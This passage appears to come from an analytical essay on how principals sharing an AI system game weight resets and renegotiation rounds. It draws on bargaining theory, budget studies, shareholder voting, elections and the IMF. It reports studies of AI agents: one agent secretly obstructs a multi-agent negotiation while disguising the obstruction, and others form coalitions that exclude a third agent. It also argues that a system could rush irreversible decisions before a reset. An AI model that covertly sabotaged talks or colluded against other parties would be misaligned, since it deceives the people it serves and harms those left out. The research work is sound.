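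Powell's argument partly fits a shared AI, because it doesn't require uncertainty about the other side and the principals know the date and size of a full reset in advance. His assumption that nobody can enforce a promise fits less well. States have no authority above them, but a shared system can carry out an agreement that gives B a weight of 0.7 on one decision even after the reset. Powell's problem still arises if the stronger principal can rewrite such agreements, or if the compensation lies outside the system. His argument also requires that B can act alone, which depends on whether B's weight is enough to decide the matter.

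The system may rush decisions even if B asks for nothing. If it plans ahead and scores all future outcomes with today's weights, it will rate the choices it expects to make after the reset lower than those it could make now. An irreversible decision before the reset then scores well because it prevents those later choices.

The theory's predictions are less certain for the side that is gaining power. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in models like Powell's, rising states want to keep the peace and let their power grow. Yet Germany and Japan, which they class as weak and rising states, went to war in the Second World War. Monteiro and Debs suggest that expected economic deterioration can be part of the reason. By analogy, a principal whose weight will rise may still rush a decision if it needs a result before the change.

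### When both sides prefer to wait

Delay can also suit both principals. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, modeled two negotiators, Ann and Bob, whose bargaining power changes only at important events such as elections. In one example, each expects to hold three quarters of the bargaining power after a certain date, when it is fixed. If a dollar on that date is worth more than two thirds of a dollar today, each thinks that waiting is worth more than 50 cents. No division of the dollar satisfies both, so they wait. When the date comes, they immediately agree on terms that follow the new balance of power.

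The delay occurs when both sides are optimistic about their future power and the new balance will last long enough to shape the agreement. The resulting loss can be as high as half of everything at stake. When elections come at regular intervals, the winner gets the most favorable terms just after an election. It has to compromise more as the next election approaches, because the other side can threaten to wait. Shortly before the election, the two sides stop agreeing altogether. This deadlock lasts longer when the election is more likely to change the balance.

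As evidence, Simsek and Yildiz cite the political scientist David Mayhew's count of important laws passed by the US Congress between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed 25% fewer in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. Simsek and Yildiz extended the count to test a prediction that delay is worse when the president cannot run again. The results matched the prediction, but there were too few data for them to be statistically significant. Mayhew's figure fits the model, but it can't show that optimism caused the difference, since a new president also arrives with plans for new laws.

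Ortner (2013), in *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power*, offers another explanation, that the policies the parties agree on affect their future power. Long deadlocks may then occur when an election is near and the parties are about equally strong. The equivalent in a shared system is a decision whose results will count towards the new weights.

The principals know the result of a full reset to 0.5, so it gives them no reason for optimism. The ordinary update rule is more likely to cause mutual delay. In the cake example, Alice expects her weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.82 once the robot has seen the color (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and Bob expects the same for himself. If another decision is worth 100 times their weight, each expects 50 from deciding now and 82 from waiting until then. If each step of delay reduces that value by 5%, both would wait up to nine steps.

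If a full reset came right after the color and before the decision, neither side would have a reason to wait. Scheduled resets can therefore prevent some delays as well as cause others. Mutual optimism is a greater danger when the principals can't foresee the new weights, as before a renegotiation round. The model applies best to decisions that need everyone's approval, because each of its negotiators can refuse a deal.

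### Spending before a budget expires

The best data on rushed decisions come from budgets. A government agency that must return unspent money at the end of the year resembles a principal whose weight is about to fall. Its power to spend ends on a known date, so it may prefer a mediocre project to none.

Liebman and Mahoney studied US federal procurement in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017). Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Information technology projects bought at year-end also had substantially lower quality ratings.

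The Department of Justice could carry over unused money to pay for later information technology. Liebman and Mahoney found that its technology projects did not show the same year-end drop in quality as those of other departments. This suggests that expiring funds cause part of the problem, although a single department may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Federal News Network's *Study* (2010) reported on earlier work by Ramji Balakrishnan, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, who argued that the familiar stories of year-end waste were inaccurate. A surge in spending alone doesn't show whether money was wasted, because an agency may sensibly hold money back for emergencies and then spend it on useful things. The quality ratings are stronger evidence, but they cover only technology projects. Klymak and Baumann (2022), who studied procurement in Ukraine, write in *Paying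 over the odds at the end of the fiscal year* that researchers have observed the surge in a number of countries.

These findings make rushing before a reset plausible but don't show how much to expect. An agency loses all of its unspent money, while B's weight only falls from 0.7 to 0.5. An agency also spends its own budget, whereas B needs the system to favor it over A. On the other hand, an agency can only buy as much in a week as its staff can process, while an AI system might carry out hundreds of decisions in the last hour before a reset.

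### Weights from the filing date

One remedy is to weigh each decision by the weights in force when a principal filed it, that is, formally asked the system to decide. Suppose B files a decision while its weight is 0.7, and the system makes it five steps later, after the reset. B now gets 70 × 0.95⁵ = 54.2 instead of 38.7. B will still rush, but only when rushing destroys less of the value than the 23% lost to five steps of delay. A gets 30 for a prompt decision and 23.2 for a late one, so it has no reason to stall.

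The parties then game when they file instead. If only A can raise a matter, A will wait until after the reset to raise it, and the nine-step calculation applies as before. If both can raise it, B will file every decision it can foresee while its weight is still 0.7. Most decisions after the reset would then still follow the old weights, and the reset would have little effect until the system cleared the backlog.

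The principals can limit this by requiring each filing to name a specific action, treating any major amendment as a new filing, and letting old filings lapse. A lapse date gives B a new deadline to rush to meet, but B no longer gains from filing vague requests years ahead.

Companies have long used a similar rule for shareholder votes. Only people who own shares on a record date may vote at the meeting, and they keep that vote even if they sell the shares before the meeting. This gives investors a reason to hold shares for just that day. Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2004), in *How and Why do Investors Trade Votes, and What Does it Mean?*, found an active market for votes among investors who lend and borrow shares, in which the average vote sold for nothing. In later work, Christoffersen, Geczy and Musto linked vote trading to support for shareholders' proposals and opposition to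 management's. *The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* describes how institutions recall shares they have lent, or stop lending them, before the record date so that they can vote, especially in companies with poor performance or weak governance.

Companies can also choose when to tell investors about the record date. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders (2022)* covers over 100,000 record dates, 91% of which firms revealed only afterward. Firms were more likely to announce the date in advance when a vote was controversial, and this tendency was associated with a lower success rate for shareholders' proposals. Once new buyers no longer received a vote, share prices fell and trading surged, which suggests that activists had been buying votes.

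A secret date makes such purchases harder to time, but it also hurts investors who simply want to vote. Hirst and Robertson object that investors must decide whether to keep lending their shares before they know what the vote is about. They propose that companies publish the agenda at least five days before the record date.

Principals in a shared system can't borrow weight unless the rules let them transfer or delegate it, so this market has no direct counterpart there. The system's operators still have to decide whether to announce in advance which date will fix the weights for a decision. Principals who know the date can arrange their filings around it, but without notice some will miss the chance to file a legitimate request.

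### A freeze on irreversible decisions

The principals could also forbid irreversible decisions for a set time before each reset. This would stop B from locking in its preferences at the last moment, and most of the pre-reset gambles described earlier would no longer offer a reward.

If a decision becomes ready just as a five-step freeze begins, the delay destroys 23% of its value, even when nobody is gaming the schedule. The freeze also gives B a stronger reason to rush. B will accept a loss of up to 45% to avoid missing the deadline, compared with up to 32% without a freeze, when a late decision waits only one step. The freeze helps A, because A has to stall only until it begins.

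During the freeze, B may try to present irreversible decisions as reversible. It could replace a five-year contract with monthly contracts that carry a ruinous cancellation fee, or delete an archive one folder at a time. A better test of reversibility is how difficult or expensive it would be to restore the previous position after the reset, counting related decisions together.

The system will also need exceptions for emergencies. A security system that has to wait five steps before fixing a dangerous vulnerability is worse than one that occasionally favors B. If B alone can declare an emergency, it will do so often, but if A must consent, A can demand something in return. An independent reviewer could judge urgency, but would have to be quick.

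A less restrictive option is for the system to score each effect of a decision by the weights due to apply when that effect occurs. In a ten-year contract signed a month before the reset, B's weight would be 0.7 for the first month and 0.5 after that. B would gain no extra influence over the later years by signing early, and the system would no longer have its own reason to rush. B could still favor plans that deliver benefits before the reset. The method works best when the new weights are known, since otherwise the system has to predict them, and the principals will argue about the prediction.

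### Carrying unused influence over

If principals rush decisions because their weight is about to expire, they could agree to let unused weight carry over past the reset. Suppose B can save 0.2 of weight by postponing a decision, then use it on that decision after the reset. If the system decides one step later, B's weight is again 0.7, and B gets 66.5 instead of 47.5. B then rushes only if haste destroys less than 5% of the value, compared with 32% without the carryover.

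According to a Chicago Booth summary of their work, Liebman and Mahoney set two conditions for letting government agencies carry over unspent money. Congress should not take the saved money for other purposes, and it should not cut an agency's later budgets because the agency has saved. Otherwise, agencies are likely to turn down the chance to carry money over. A principal would have the same worry if its partners could cancel its savings or cite them as a reason to give it less weight in the next round.

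Liebman and Mahoney also warn that carry-over reduces Congress's control and may encourage agencies to procrastinate, although they consider the benefits greater. The loss of control is more serious in a shared AI because extra influence for B always means less for A, whereas one agency's savings need not shrink other agencies' budgets. B could save influence on decisions it barely cares about, then use it all on one that matters greatly to A. If B could save without limit, a reset would do little to restore A's influence.

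Capping savings and limiting how much a principal can spend on one decision would reduce this danger. Savings could also expire, but B would then rush to use them before they did. Staggering the expiry dates, so that each piece of saved influence lasts equally long, would at least avoid one large rush at the reset.

### Patterns in decision dates

Most delays won't appear in a log that contains only the dates of decisions, because a principal that keeps quiet leaves no entry. The log should also show when the system had enough information to decide, when each principal first raised the matter, and when anyone asked for more time. Operators can then look for different patterns under each rule.

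| Rule | What to check | Pattern that suggests gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Dates of irreversible decisions | Decisions that favor the falling principal bunch before the reset, and those that favor the rising one bunch after it |
| Filing-date weights | Filings, amendments and withdrawals | The falling principal files many vague requests before the reset and later amends or drops them |
| Freeze | The last steps before the freeze, and exceptions during it | Rushed decisions come just before the freeze, followed by more "emergencies" and short contracts that are costly to cancel |
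| Carry-over | Savings and large withdrawals | A principal saves on matters that don't affect it and spends heavily on a rival's priorities |

Suppose each period between resets has ten steps, and the log contains 40 irreversible decisions from several periods. If their dates were random and independent, about four would fall in the last step before a reset, and the chance of ten or more would be about 0.5%. Such a cluster suggests that the dates aren't random, but it doesn't prove that people rushed decisions because the weights were about to change, since people also finish ordinary work before a deadline.

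The direction of each principal's change in weight helps distinguish a strategic rush from an ordinary deadline effect. An ordinary deadline should affect everyone's decisions, even before a reset that barely changes the weights. A strategic rush should appear mainly in decisions that favor a principal whose weight is about to fall, and it should grow with the expected loss. If the same firm rushes before resets that will lower its weight and stalls before those that will raise it, habit or workload is unlikely to explain the pattern.

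The quality of the decisions also matters, as it did in the budget studies. Reviewers who don't know when the system made each decision can rate a sample from the last steps before a reset and another from the middle of the period. If the late decisions are as good as the mid-period ones, the surge may not harm the system's work, although it can still shift benefits from one principal to another.

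## Threats and hold-outs before a renegotiation round

In a renegotiation round, unlike in a full reset, the new weights depend heavily on the principals' fallbacks. A principal can therefore gain by acting before the talks to make their failure less harmful to itself or more harmful to the others.

Before a renegotiation round, a firm might build its own system, copy shared data or line up another supplier. It might also prepare to withdraw data that its partners need. Employers and unions do much the same before a strike deadline, when employers build up stocks and look for replacement workers and unions arrange strike pay. The threats relevant here are effective because the other principals can hold a partner to the agreed weights while they are in force, but need its consent once the weights are open again.

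### How fallbacks set the shares

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution to such bargaining problems in 1950. He began with the properties that a reasonable agreement should have. It should waste nothing and treat parties in identical positions alike. It shouldn't depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, or change when the parties lose an option that they wouldn't have chosen anyway. Only one rule meets all these conditions. The parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks,

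$$(u_A-d_A)(u_B-d_B)$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are what A and B get from the agreement, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their fallbacks. If they have a fixed total $V$ to divide, each gets its fallback plus half of what the agreement adds:

$$u_A=d_A+\frac{V-d_A-d_B}{2}=\frac{V+d_A-d_B}{2}$$

A therefore gains half a unit for every unit by which it raises its own fallback or lowers B's. The fallbacks affect the deal even though neither happens if the talks succeed.

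### A threat that costs both sides

Suppose the system's benefits are worth 100 and it divides them in proportion to the weights, so a weight of 0.6 is worth 60. A and B each have a fallback of 20 and would agree on 50 each. Before the round, either can spend 5 to cut the other's fallback to 0, for example by preparing to withdraw data the other would need to run a system alone.

| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
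|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 55 |
| **A threatens** | A 55, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

If only A threatens, the formula gives it (100 + 20 − 0) / 2 = 60, or 55 after subtracting the 5 it loses by making the threat. A does better by threatening whether or not B does, and the same is true of B, so both threaten and each ends up with 45 instead of 50. The new weights are 0.5 each, the same as without threats, so someone who looked only at the weights would not notice the waste. Cutting the other side's fallback by 20 gains the attacker 10, so a threat is worthwhile whenever the attacker loses less than 10 by making it.

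Spending 5 to raise one's own fallback by 20 leads to the same four results. If the talks fail, however, each principal is left with −5 after two attacks but 35 after two investments. A backup system can also be useful if the shared one breaks down. A contractual ban on deliberately damaging a partner's fallback is therefore easier to justify than a ban on independent systems.

### Division rules and the waste they provoke

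The principals could agree beforehand to divide the benefits by a rule that rewards threats less. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three such rules in a mathematical model. Two parties claim the same piece of land. Each divides its labor between producing goods and acquiring "guns", which can also stand for legal costs or lobbying. More guns improve a party's chances of winning a fight over the land. Because extra land is worth less to a party that already has a lot, both prefer sharing it to a winner-take-all fight.

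The rules use each party's fallback and its ideal, which is the most it could get while leaving the other party no worse off than in a fight. Under "split the surplus", both gain the same amount over their fallbacks. Under "equal sacrifice", both give up the same amount from their ideals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

When the parties are identical, they divert the least labor to guns under the equal-sacrifice rule and the most under the split-the-surplus rule, with Kalai–Smorodinsky in between. This wasted labor is the only difference between the outcomes, because the parties share the land equally under every rule. Under split-the-surplus, a party that makes a gun keeps the benefit of a better fallback, while the smaller surplus hurts both parties. Under equal sacrifice, a gun directly reduces its owner's ideal and helps only indirectly,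 by lowering the other side's ideal.

Anbarci and colleagues left out the Nash solution because it was hard to compare mathematically, though in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. A variation on the earlier illustration shows all four solutions. Each principal values its weight at 100 times the weight's square root, as in the earlier gamble example. Both start with fallbacks of 20 and would agree on equal weights, worth 70.7 to each. A then cuts B's fallback to 0.

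| Division rule | A's new weight | Value to A | A's gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 0.640 | 80.0 | 9.3 |
| Nash | 0.576 | 75.9 | 5.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.555 | 74.5 | 3.8 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.514 | 71.7 | 1.0 |

If the threat costs 5, it pays under split the surplus, barely pays under Nash, and loses money under the other two rules.

In the first illustration, each extra unit of weight was worth the same, so all four rules give A 60 and B 40 after A's threat. Before adopting equal sacrifice, the principals should check whether extra weight is worth less to those who already have a lot.

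The parties should also check how similar they are. In numerical examples with unequal parties, Anbarci and colleagues found that no rule was best for both when the differences were large enough. The split-the-surplus and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules were never best for both. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource in the Context of the Classical Liberal Argument for Peace* later added trade between the parties. When the gains from trade are large, at least one of the two extreme rules can support peace without any arming, while Nash bargaining always leads to some. When the gains are small, every rule leads to some arming.

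The land model assumes that everyone knows what each outcome is worth to everyone else. In a shared system, equal sacrifice would give a principal a reason to exaggerate how much it would value its ideal outcome. The model also assumes that the parties can't make enforceable agreements about guns, but principals can block some threats, such as sudden withdrawal of shared data, through a contract or the system itself.

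### Talks that run to the last minute

Negotiators often wait until a deadline before they agree. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published the classic laboratory evidence in 1988. In their experiments, pairs of players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets, and got nothing unless they agreed before time ran out. Agreements bunched near the deadline. Changing the bargaining conditions affected this bunching much less than it affected other aspects of the outcome. Litigation shows a similar pattern. Williams found in 1983 that 70% of the cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

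It can be rational to wait and make the last possible offer, because the other side then has no time for a counteroffer and must accept or take its fallback. But a late offer can also fail through a misunderstanding or a technical fault. Suppose party A could have 50 now, or could hold out for 55 with some risk that the talks collapse and it gets only its fallback. If its fallback is 20, holding out gives A more on average as long as the risk is below 14% (5 / 35). That threshold falls to 9% with a fallback of 0 and rises to 33% with a fallback of 40.

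A harsh fallback discourages reckless hold-outs, but it doesn't necessarily produce early agreements. In some models of bargaining with private information, worse fallbacks lead to more agreements, but a larger share of them come right at the deadline.

The laboratory players had only one deal to make, while principals usually have to keep working together and may care about their reputation. Still, a shared system shouldn't depend on the principals agreeing early. A system that has to plan work for the day after the round needs a set of weights to use if the talks are still open.

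### Three defaults if talks fail

The default rule sets the weights that apply if there is no deal, so it determines much of what each side would get without one. In another invented example, A's old weight is 0.3 and B's is 0.7. The system produces 100 per period when the principals cooperate and 80 during a deadlock, because they share less data. If the system stops, A can get 30 per period from its own system and B can get 10 from its own.

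| Default | A and B during deadlock | Nash division (A, B) | Shares for A that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights continue | 24, 56 | 34, 66 | 24 to 44 |
| Equal weights apply | 40, 40 | 50, 50 | 40 to 60 |
| The AI stops | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 30 to 90 |

If the old weights continue by default, B gains from holding out. It can reject a proposal for equal weights, which would give it 50, and keep 56. A has less to gain from a scheduled round, because the weights can barely change unless B agrees.

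A can still pressure B by making the deadlock worse. If A withholds more data and production during the deadlock falls from 80 to 60, B loses 14 and A only 6. The Nash division then gives A 38 instead of 34. American unions can use a similar tactic when a contract expires. Their members may keep working under the old terms but cooperate less, which labor economists call a holdout.

With equal weights as the default, A is the side that can hold out. It received 30 per period before the round and would get 40 if the talks failed, so it won't agree to extend the old weights. Damaging the system no longer helps either side in the talks, because both lose equally and the Nash division stays at 50 each. But this default is a full reset unless both sides agree to something else, so it brings back the reasons to gamble or rush decisions before the reset date.

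A stoppage favors the party with the best alternative outside the system. Here that is A, which would get as much alone as it did with its old weight, while B would fall from 70 to 10. If their alternatives were reversed, B could hold out. Both have a reason to spend money on their own systems before the round, since each extra 10 that A can earn alone brings it 5 in the talks. A deadlock also destroys 60 per period, compared with 20 under the other defaults. Stopping a security service would also expose people outside the dispute.

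Of the three, resetting to equal weights rewards threats against the system's work the least. As with any reset, the principals must choose it before their weights diverge. A round that could change the weights only slightly would also put less at stake.

Principals may also end up with the default because the talks take too long. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents with separate tasks negotiate for time on one shared machine. When negotiation time counted toward the agents' deadlines, some avoided the talks and relied on the scheduler's default allocation. This could lead to inefficient schedules or leave an agent short of machine time, so the researchers stopped counting negotiation time. The agents bargained over machine time rather than priority weights, but a principal facing an urgent decision would have the same reason to skip a slow round.

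### One hold-out among several principals

When every principal must consent, each wants to be the last to sign. Suppose five principals can share 100 if they all agree, and each has a fallback of 10. An equal split gives each 20. If four settle first and then bargain as a bloc with the fifth, the Nash bargaining solution gives the fifth 35 and the others 16.25 each. If all five wait to be last, they never reach an agreement.

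Letting any four of the five principals decide removes the single veto. It also lets those four give the fifth almost no weight, so the rule needs a minimum weight for each principal.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five language-model agents with different private goals negotiate a series of projects, each with five issues and four options per issue. A proposal needed four of the five votes to pass. One agent secretly wanted no deal and had to disguise its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. It could block a proposal only if another agent also voted no.

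Baseline agreement rates varied widely by model. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning reached agreement in 41.5% of games. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning did so in 99.5%, but in about two thirds of those agreements at least one agent accepted less than its own minimum. A high agreement rate can therefore mean that agents give in too easily.

After each game, some of the agents scored their trust in each of the others and carried the scores into the next game. They identified the saboteur within a few games. Knowing this alone did not significantly improve outcomes, but agreement rates rose by up to 23 percentage points when the agents also received instructions on how to use the scores.

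One scoring method in the study suggests what a shared system's log could track:

- how often a principal voted no when a single vote decided the result;
- how often it rejected deals that most others accepted;
- how often its own proposals failed by the narrowest possible margin;
- how often its votes contradicted the priorities it had stated.

These signs are more useful for spotting a principal that wants no deal than one that is holding out for better terms. The second will agree once the offer is good enough, and until then it may look like any other hard bargainer.

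### Freezing fallbacks before the race begins

Another remedy is to use fallbacks estimated at an earlier date. An auditor estimates what each principal could get alone, and the principals later use those figures to divide the benefits, even if their real fallbacks have since changed. In the first illustration, audited fallbacks of 20 each give each principal 50. If A then spends 5 to cut B's real fallback to 0, A still receives 50 and is left with 45, so it no longer gains from the threat.

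However, the figures have to bind the principals. If A can refuse the result and walk out, it can point out that failed talks would leave B with nothing and A with 20. The real fallbacks then determine the outcome, and A gets 60 as before. To prevent this, the principals could have the system apply the formula automatically and negotiate only changes that everyone prefers. They could also require compensation for deliberate damage. If A has to compensate B for the 20 that B lost when talks fail, A's fallback becomes 0 and B's returns to 20. A would then get 40 from an agreement, or 35 after subtracting the 5 it gave up to make the threat.

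Freezing fallbacks at an audit may also just cause the attacks to happen earlier. If both principals know the audit date, each can attack the other's fallback shortly before it, and both net 45 again. The attack may even take less effort, because A needs to keep B's fallback low only until the audit rather than until the round.

An audit before the principals sign their first agreement avoids most of this, since they have no shared data to withdraw yet. But the audited figures go out of date. If B later builds a good system and its real fallback rises to 60, the frozen formula will still offer it 50, so B would leave even though the two produce 100 together and only 80 apart. A clause guaranteeing each principal at least its current fallback would keep B in the system with 60 and leave A with 40. B would then gain from improving its fallback only once it exceeded 50, so most small investments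 in bargaining power would still earn nothing.

The case for freezing rests on this arithmetic, not on experiments. It also depends on the auditor's estimate of what a principal could do alone, usually made without having seen it try. Principals have good reason to exaggerate what they could do, as Critch warned about fallbacks in general. Where no credible audit is possible, equal weights may be a safer default because they require no such estimate.

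### Patience as a setting

Principals may leave the negotiations to AI agents, which gives them another way to gain bargaining power. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. The party that makes the first offer gets this share of the surplus:

$$\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}$$

Here $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ measure patience as the value today of one unit received a round later. If both are 0.90 and A makes the first offer, A gets 53%. If A's patience rises to 0.95, its share rises to 69%.

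People can't easily change how much a delay hurts them, but they can tell an AI agent to act as if it hurt less. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied this in 9,840 negotiations between agents running on nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The prompts stated how patient each side was. The experimental design could explain part of the variation in how the two sides split the surplus, and stated patience accounted for 90% of that part.

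In Rubinstein's model the parties agree at once, so extra patience causes no loss. The agents in Liang and Xu's experiment needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the best possible surplus, depending on the patience setting. The best setting differed by role and model, so a principal can't just choose the highest one.

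When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's average share of the surplus also varied by provider, from 40% with OpenAI's models to 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In 19.2% of negotiations, weaker models accepted deals that lost one party money, while the strongest models never did.

These results come from two-party supply contracts, but the basic problem is likely to arise in talks about priority weights too, because prompting an agent to be patient resembles the threats in the first illustration. It can win a larger share for one principal, but if both do it, they may only delay the deal. Principals could require every negotiating agent to use the same model and the same published patience setting, though this would be difficult to enforce if each principal runs its own agent.

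AI agents also sometimes keep promises when they would gain by breaking them. Kumar and colleagues analyzed more than 1,500 records from eight models and found agents giving up a better place in the queue to honor an earlier deal. One agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". This happened mainly with newer frontier models and required memory from one task to the next. In the same experiments, agents formed coalitions that shut other agents out, so cooperation between two negotiators can harm a third.

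### Commitments to renegotiate

If two AI agents make incompatible demands and neither backs down, both may end up with their fallbacks. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate the problem with two assistants that schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favorite slot because it expects the other to give way. Agents that can read each other's programs might avoid this outcome by committing in advance to a second attempt.

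A renegotiation program adds a step to the assistant's ordinary program, which serves as its default:

1. It checks whether the other side also uses a renegotiation program.
2. It works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. It proposes an outcome that is at least as good for everyone.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

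In the scheduling example, both programs could use Slot 3 whenever they would otherwise clash, so each principal would get 1 instead of 0. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that guarantees everyone a result at least as good as the default, whatever the default would have been.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no player expects to lose by using some program of this kind. A player also does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to a particular minimum, which is the lowest payoff that the player could receive in any Pareto optimal outcome. In the scheduling example, this minimum is 1 for each principal.

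The guarantee is weaker when the principals divide a fixed total. If they can split 100 in any way, one Pareto optimal outcome gives A everything and B nothing, and another does the reverse. The guaranteed minimum is therefore 0 for each, below their original fallbacks of 20. It would protect them from worse outcomes, such as a fight in which both carry out expensive threats, but it wouldn't secure a fair share for either or return the 5 that each spent preparing its threat.

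The proof assumes that other programs won't punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. When no renegotiation takes place, they must respond exactly as they would to the player's default program. In practice, A might demand more because B's willingness to renegotiate makes a clash less dangerous. The model also assumes that programs can read each other's code accurately and that both sides know all the payoffs. Two companies that send language models to negotiate would meet neither condition today, partly because reading a model's prompt doesn't prove how the model will act.

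Commitments can also start a race. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a period before the talks in which each agent decides what to commit to and when to learn about the other's commitments. One agent might commit early to never accepting less than half. Its rival might refuse to read messages about that commitment until it can make its own, hoping to make the early demand ineffective. If both agents commit before looking, their demands may be incompatible.

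That model leaves out private information, doubtful commitments and disputes among more than two agents, all of which may arise in a shared system. Agents can prepare for a scheduled round, so the principals would have to agree on a renegotiation procedure well before it, ideally when they first set up the system.

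## Deciding who may call, bring forward or postpone a reset

Principals who agree on a reset must also decide who controls its date. A principal can benefit from controlling the date even if it has no say over the new weights, because it can call the reset when its weight is low or postpone it when its weight is high.

### What control of the date is worth

In the earlier example of a shared security system, Firm A expected 60% of alerts to be genuine and Firm B expected 40%. Suppose half the alerts are genuine, so both firms are equally wrong. Each alert is then equally likely to multiply or divide the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.5. Four alerts arrive, and after each one the system makes a decision worth 100 times A's weight to A and 100 times B's weight to B. With no reset, or with a full reset on a fixed date, each firm gets 200 in total on average.

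If A alone may call one full reset, it does best by calling it as soon as its weight drops below one half. A then gets 221.4 on average and B gets 178.6. If instead a reset is scheduled just after the second alert and only A may cancel it, A will cancel when both alerts have gone in A's favor. The right to cancel raises A's average to 213.9.

If both firms may call a reset as often as they like, whichever has the lower weight will call one immediately. Every decision then uses equal weights, so letting the weights follow accuracy has no effect.

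| Rule | Who gains from moving the date | What the principals would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | The trailing principal wants it earlier and the leader wants it later, but neither can move it alone | Whether an emergency justifies an exception |
| Call by any one principal | The principal that is behind | How many calls each may make, and with how much notice |
| Call by a qualified majority | Those who can complete the majority or block it | How to count the votes, and what the last supporter may ask in return |
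| Trigger, such as a weight below 0.1 | A principal close to the trigger, or a leader who can keep the trigger from being met | Whether the event has happened, and whether somebody caused it |

Under a majority rule, how votes are counted matters as much as the threshold. Suppose five principals began with 0.2 each, and one now has 0.6 while the others have 0.1 each. A full reset would take 0.4 from the leader and give 0.1 to each of the others. If votes follow current weights, the leader can pass or block anything under a simple majority. Under an 85% rule it can still block a reset, since the other four have only 0.4 in total. If each principal has one vote and four votes are enough, the other four can call a reset whenever one principal pulls ahead.

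Neither way of counting protects both sides. One alternative is to set reset dates in advance and allow a change only if the principals with the highest and lowest weights both agree. In a dispute over a full reset, one of them will usually refuse, but they could still agree to move the date when it suits both, for example because the system is down for repairs.

### Evidence from early elections

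A full reset to equal weights attracts a caller that is behind, but a reset that bases the new weights on recent results attracts one whose record looks unusually good and may soon get worse. Prime ministers who can choose an election date have the same reason to call it while their record looks good.

Schleiter and Tavits (2016), in *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, measured how much governments gain at the polls by choosing when to hold an election. They studied 318 parliamentary elections in 27 European countries from 1945, or the start of democracy, to June 2013. Using news reports and other records, they classed 44 as opportunistic, meaning the government called them early to exploit its popularity, a strong performance or a weak opposition. Another 186 were regular, and 88 followed a government's failure, such as the loss of a coalition partner.

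The prime minister's party won 39.0% of the vote on average in opportunistic elections and 31.3% in regular ones. Prime ministers stayed in office after 75% of the opportunistic elections and 49% of the regular ones. But governments call early elections when they expect to do well, so their existing popularity may fully explain these gaps.

To separate the effect of election timing from that of popularity, Schleiter and Tavits scored how much power each constitution gives the prime minister to dissolve parliament. These powers strongly predict early elections. They mostly date from constitutional settlements that the sitting government didn't write, so they should have no other link to how well it is doing. Schleiter and Tavits used the scores to predict which elections would be opportunistic, then compared vote shares. After they controlled for the previous vote of the prime minister's party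 and the state of the economy, an opportunistic election added about 5 percentage points to the party's vote share.

That estimate assumes that dissolution powers affect the result only through the election date, an assumption nobody can test fully. The effect also falls to between 2 and 2.25 points when the sample includes only Western Europe. Control of the date still seems to help on average.

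Calling an early election doesn't always help a prime minister, who gives up the rest of the current term and may lose. The political scientist Alastair Smith argued that an early call also gives voters a reason to expect bad news, since a government confident about next year could wait. Similarly, if a firm sharing an AI system suddenly wants its recent forecasts to count, the other principals could suspect that it expects its next ones to be worse.

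The 5-point figure doesn't carry over to priority weights, because part of a prime minister's advantage comes from surprising the opposition before a campaign, and calculating weights by formula involves no campaign. But a principal may know more than its partners about its future accuracy, for instance because it is about to lose a data source.

Schleiter and Tavits note that early elections in Sweden don't begin a new parliamentary term, which removes the reward for opportunism. A similar rule would be useful for resets. Suppose A calls an early reset after a lucky streak and gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, with benefits worth 100 per step. If the early reset starts a new ten-step period, A gains 100. If the next reset stays on its old date, two steps away, A gains only 20.

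### Voting shares at the IMF

The best-documented case of scheduled renegotiation among many principals is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member has a quota. According to the IMF (2026), quotas determine what members must contribute, guide how much they can borrow and, together with a small number of basic votes, set their voting power. The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires the Board of Governors to review quotas at least every five years and to propose an adjustment "if it deems it appropriate".

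The calendar therefore guarantees a review but not a change. The latest agreed quota increase can take effect only with written consent from members holding at least 85% of total quotas, as they stood in November 2023, and from participants with at least 90% of a separate set of credit lines to the Fund (IMF, 2025). The start date of the new quotas therefore depends partly on members' shares under the old ones.

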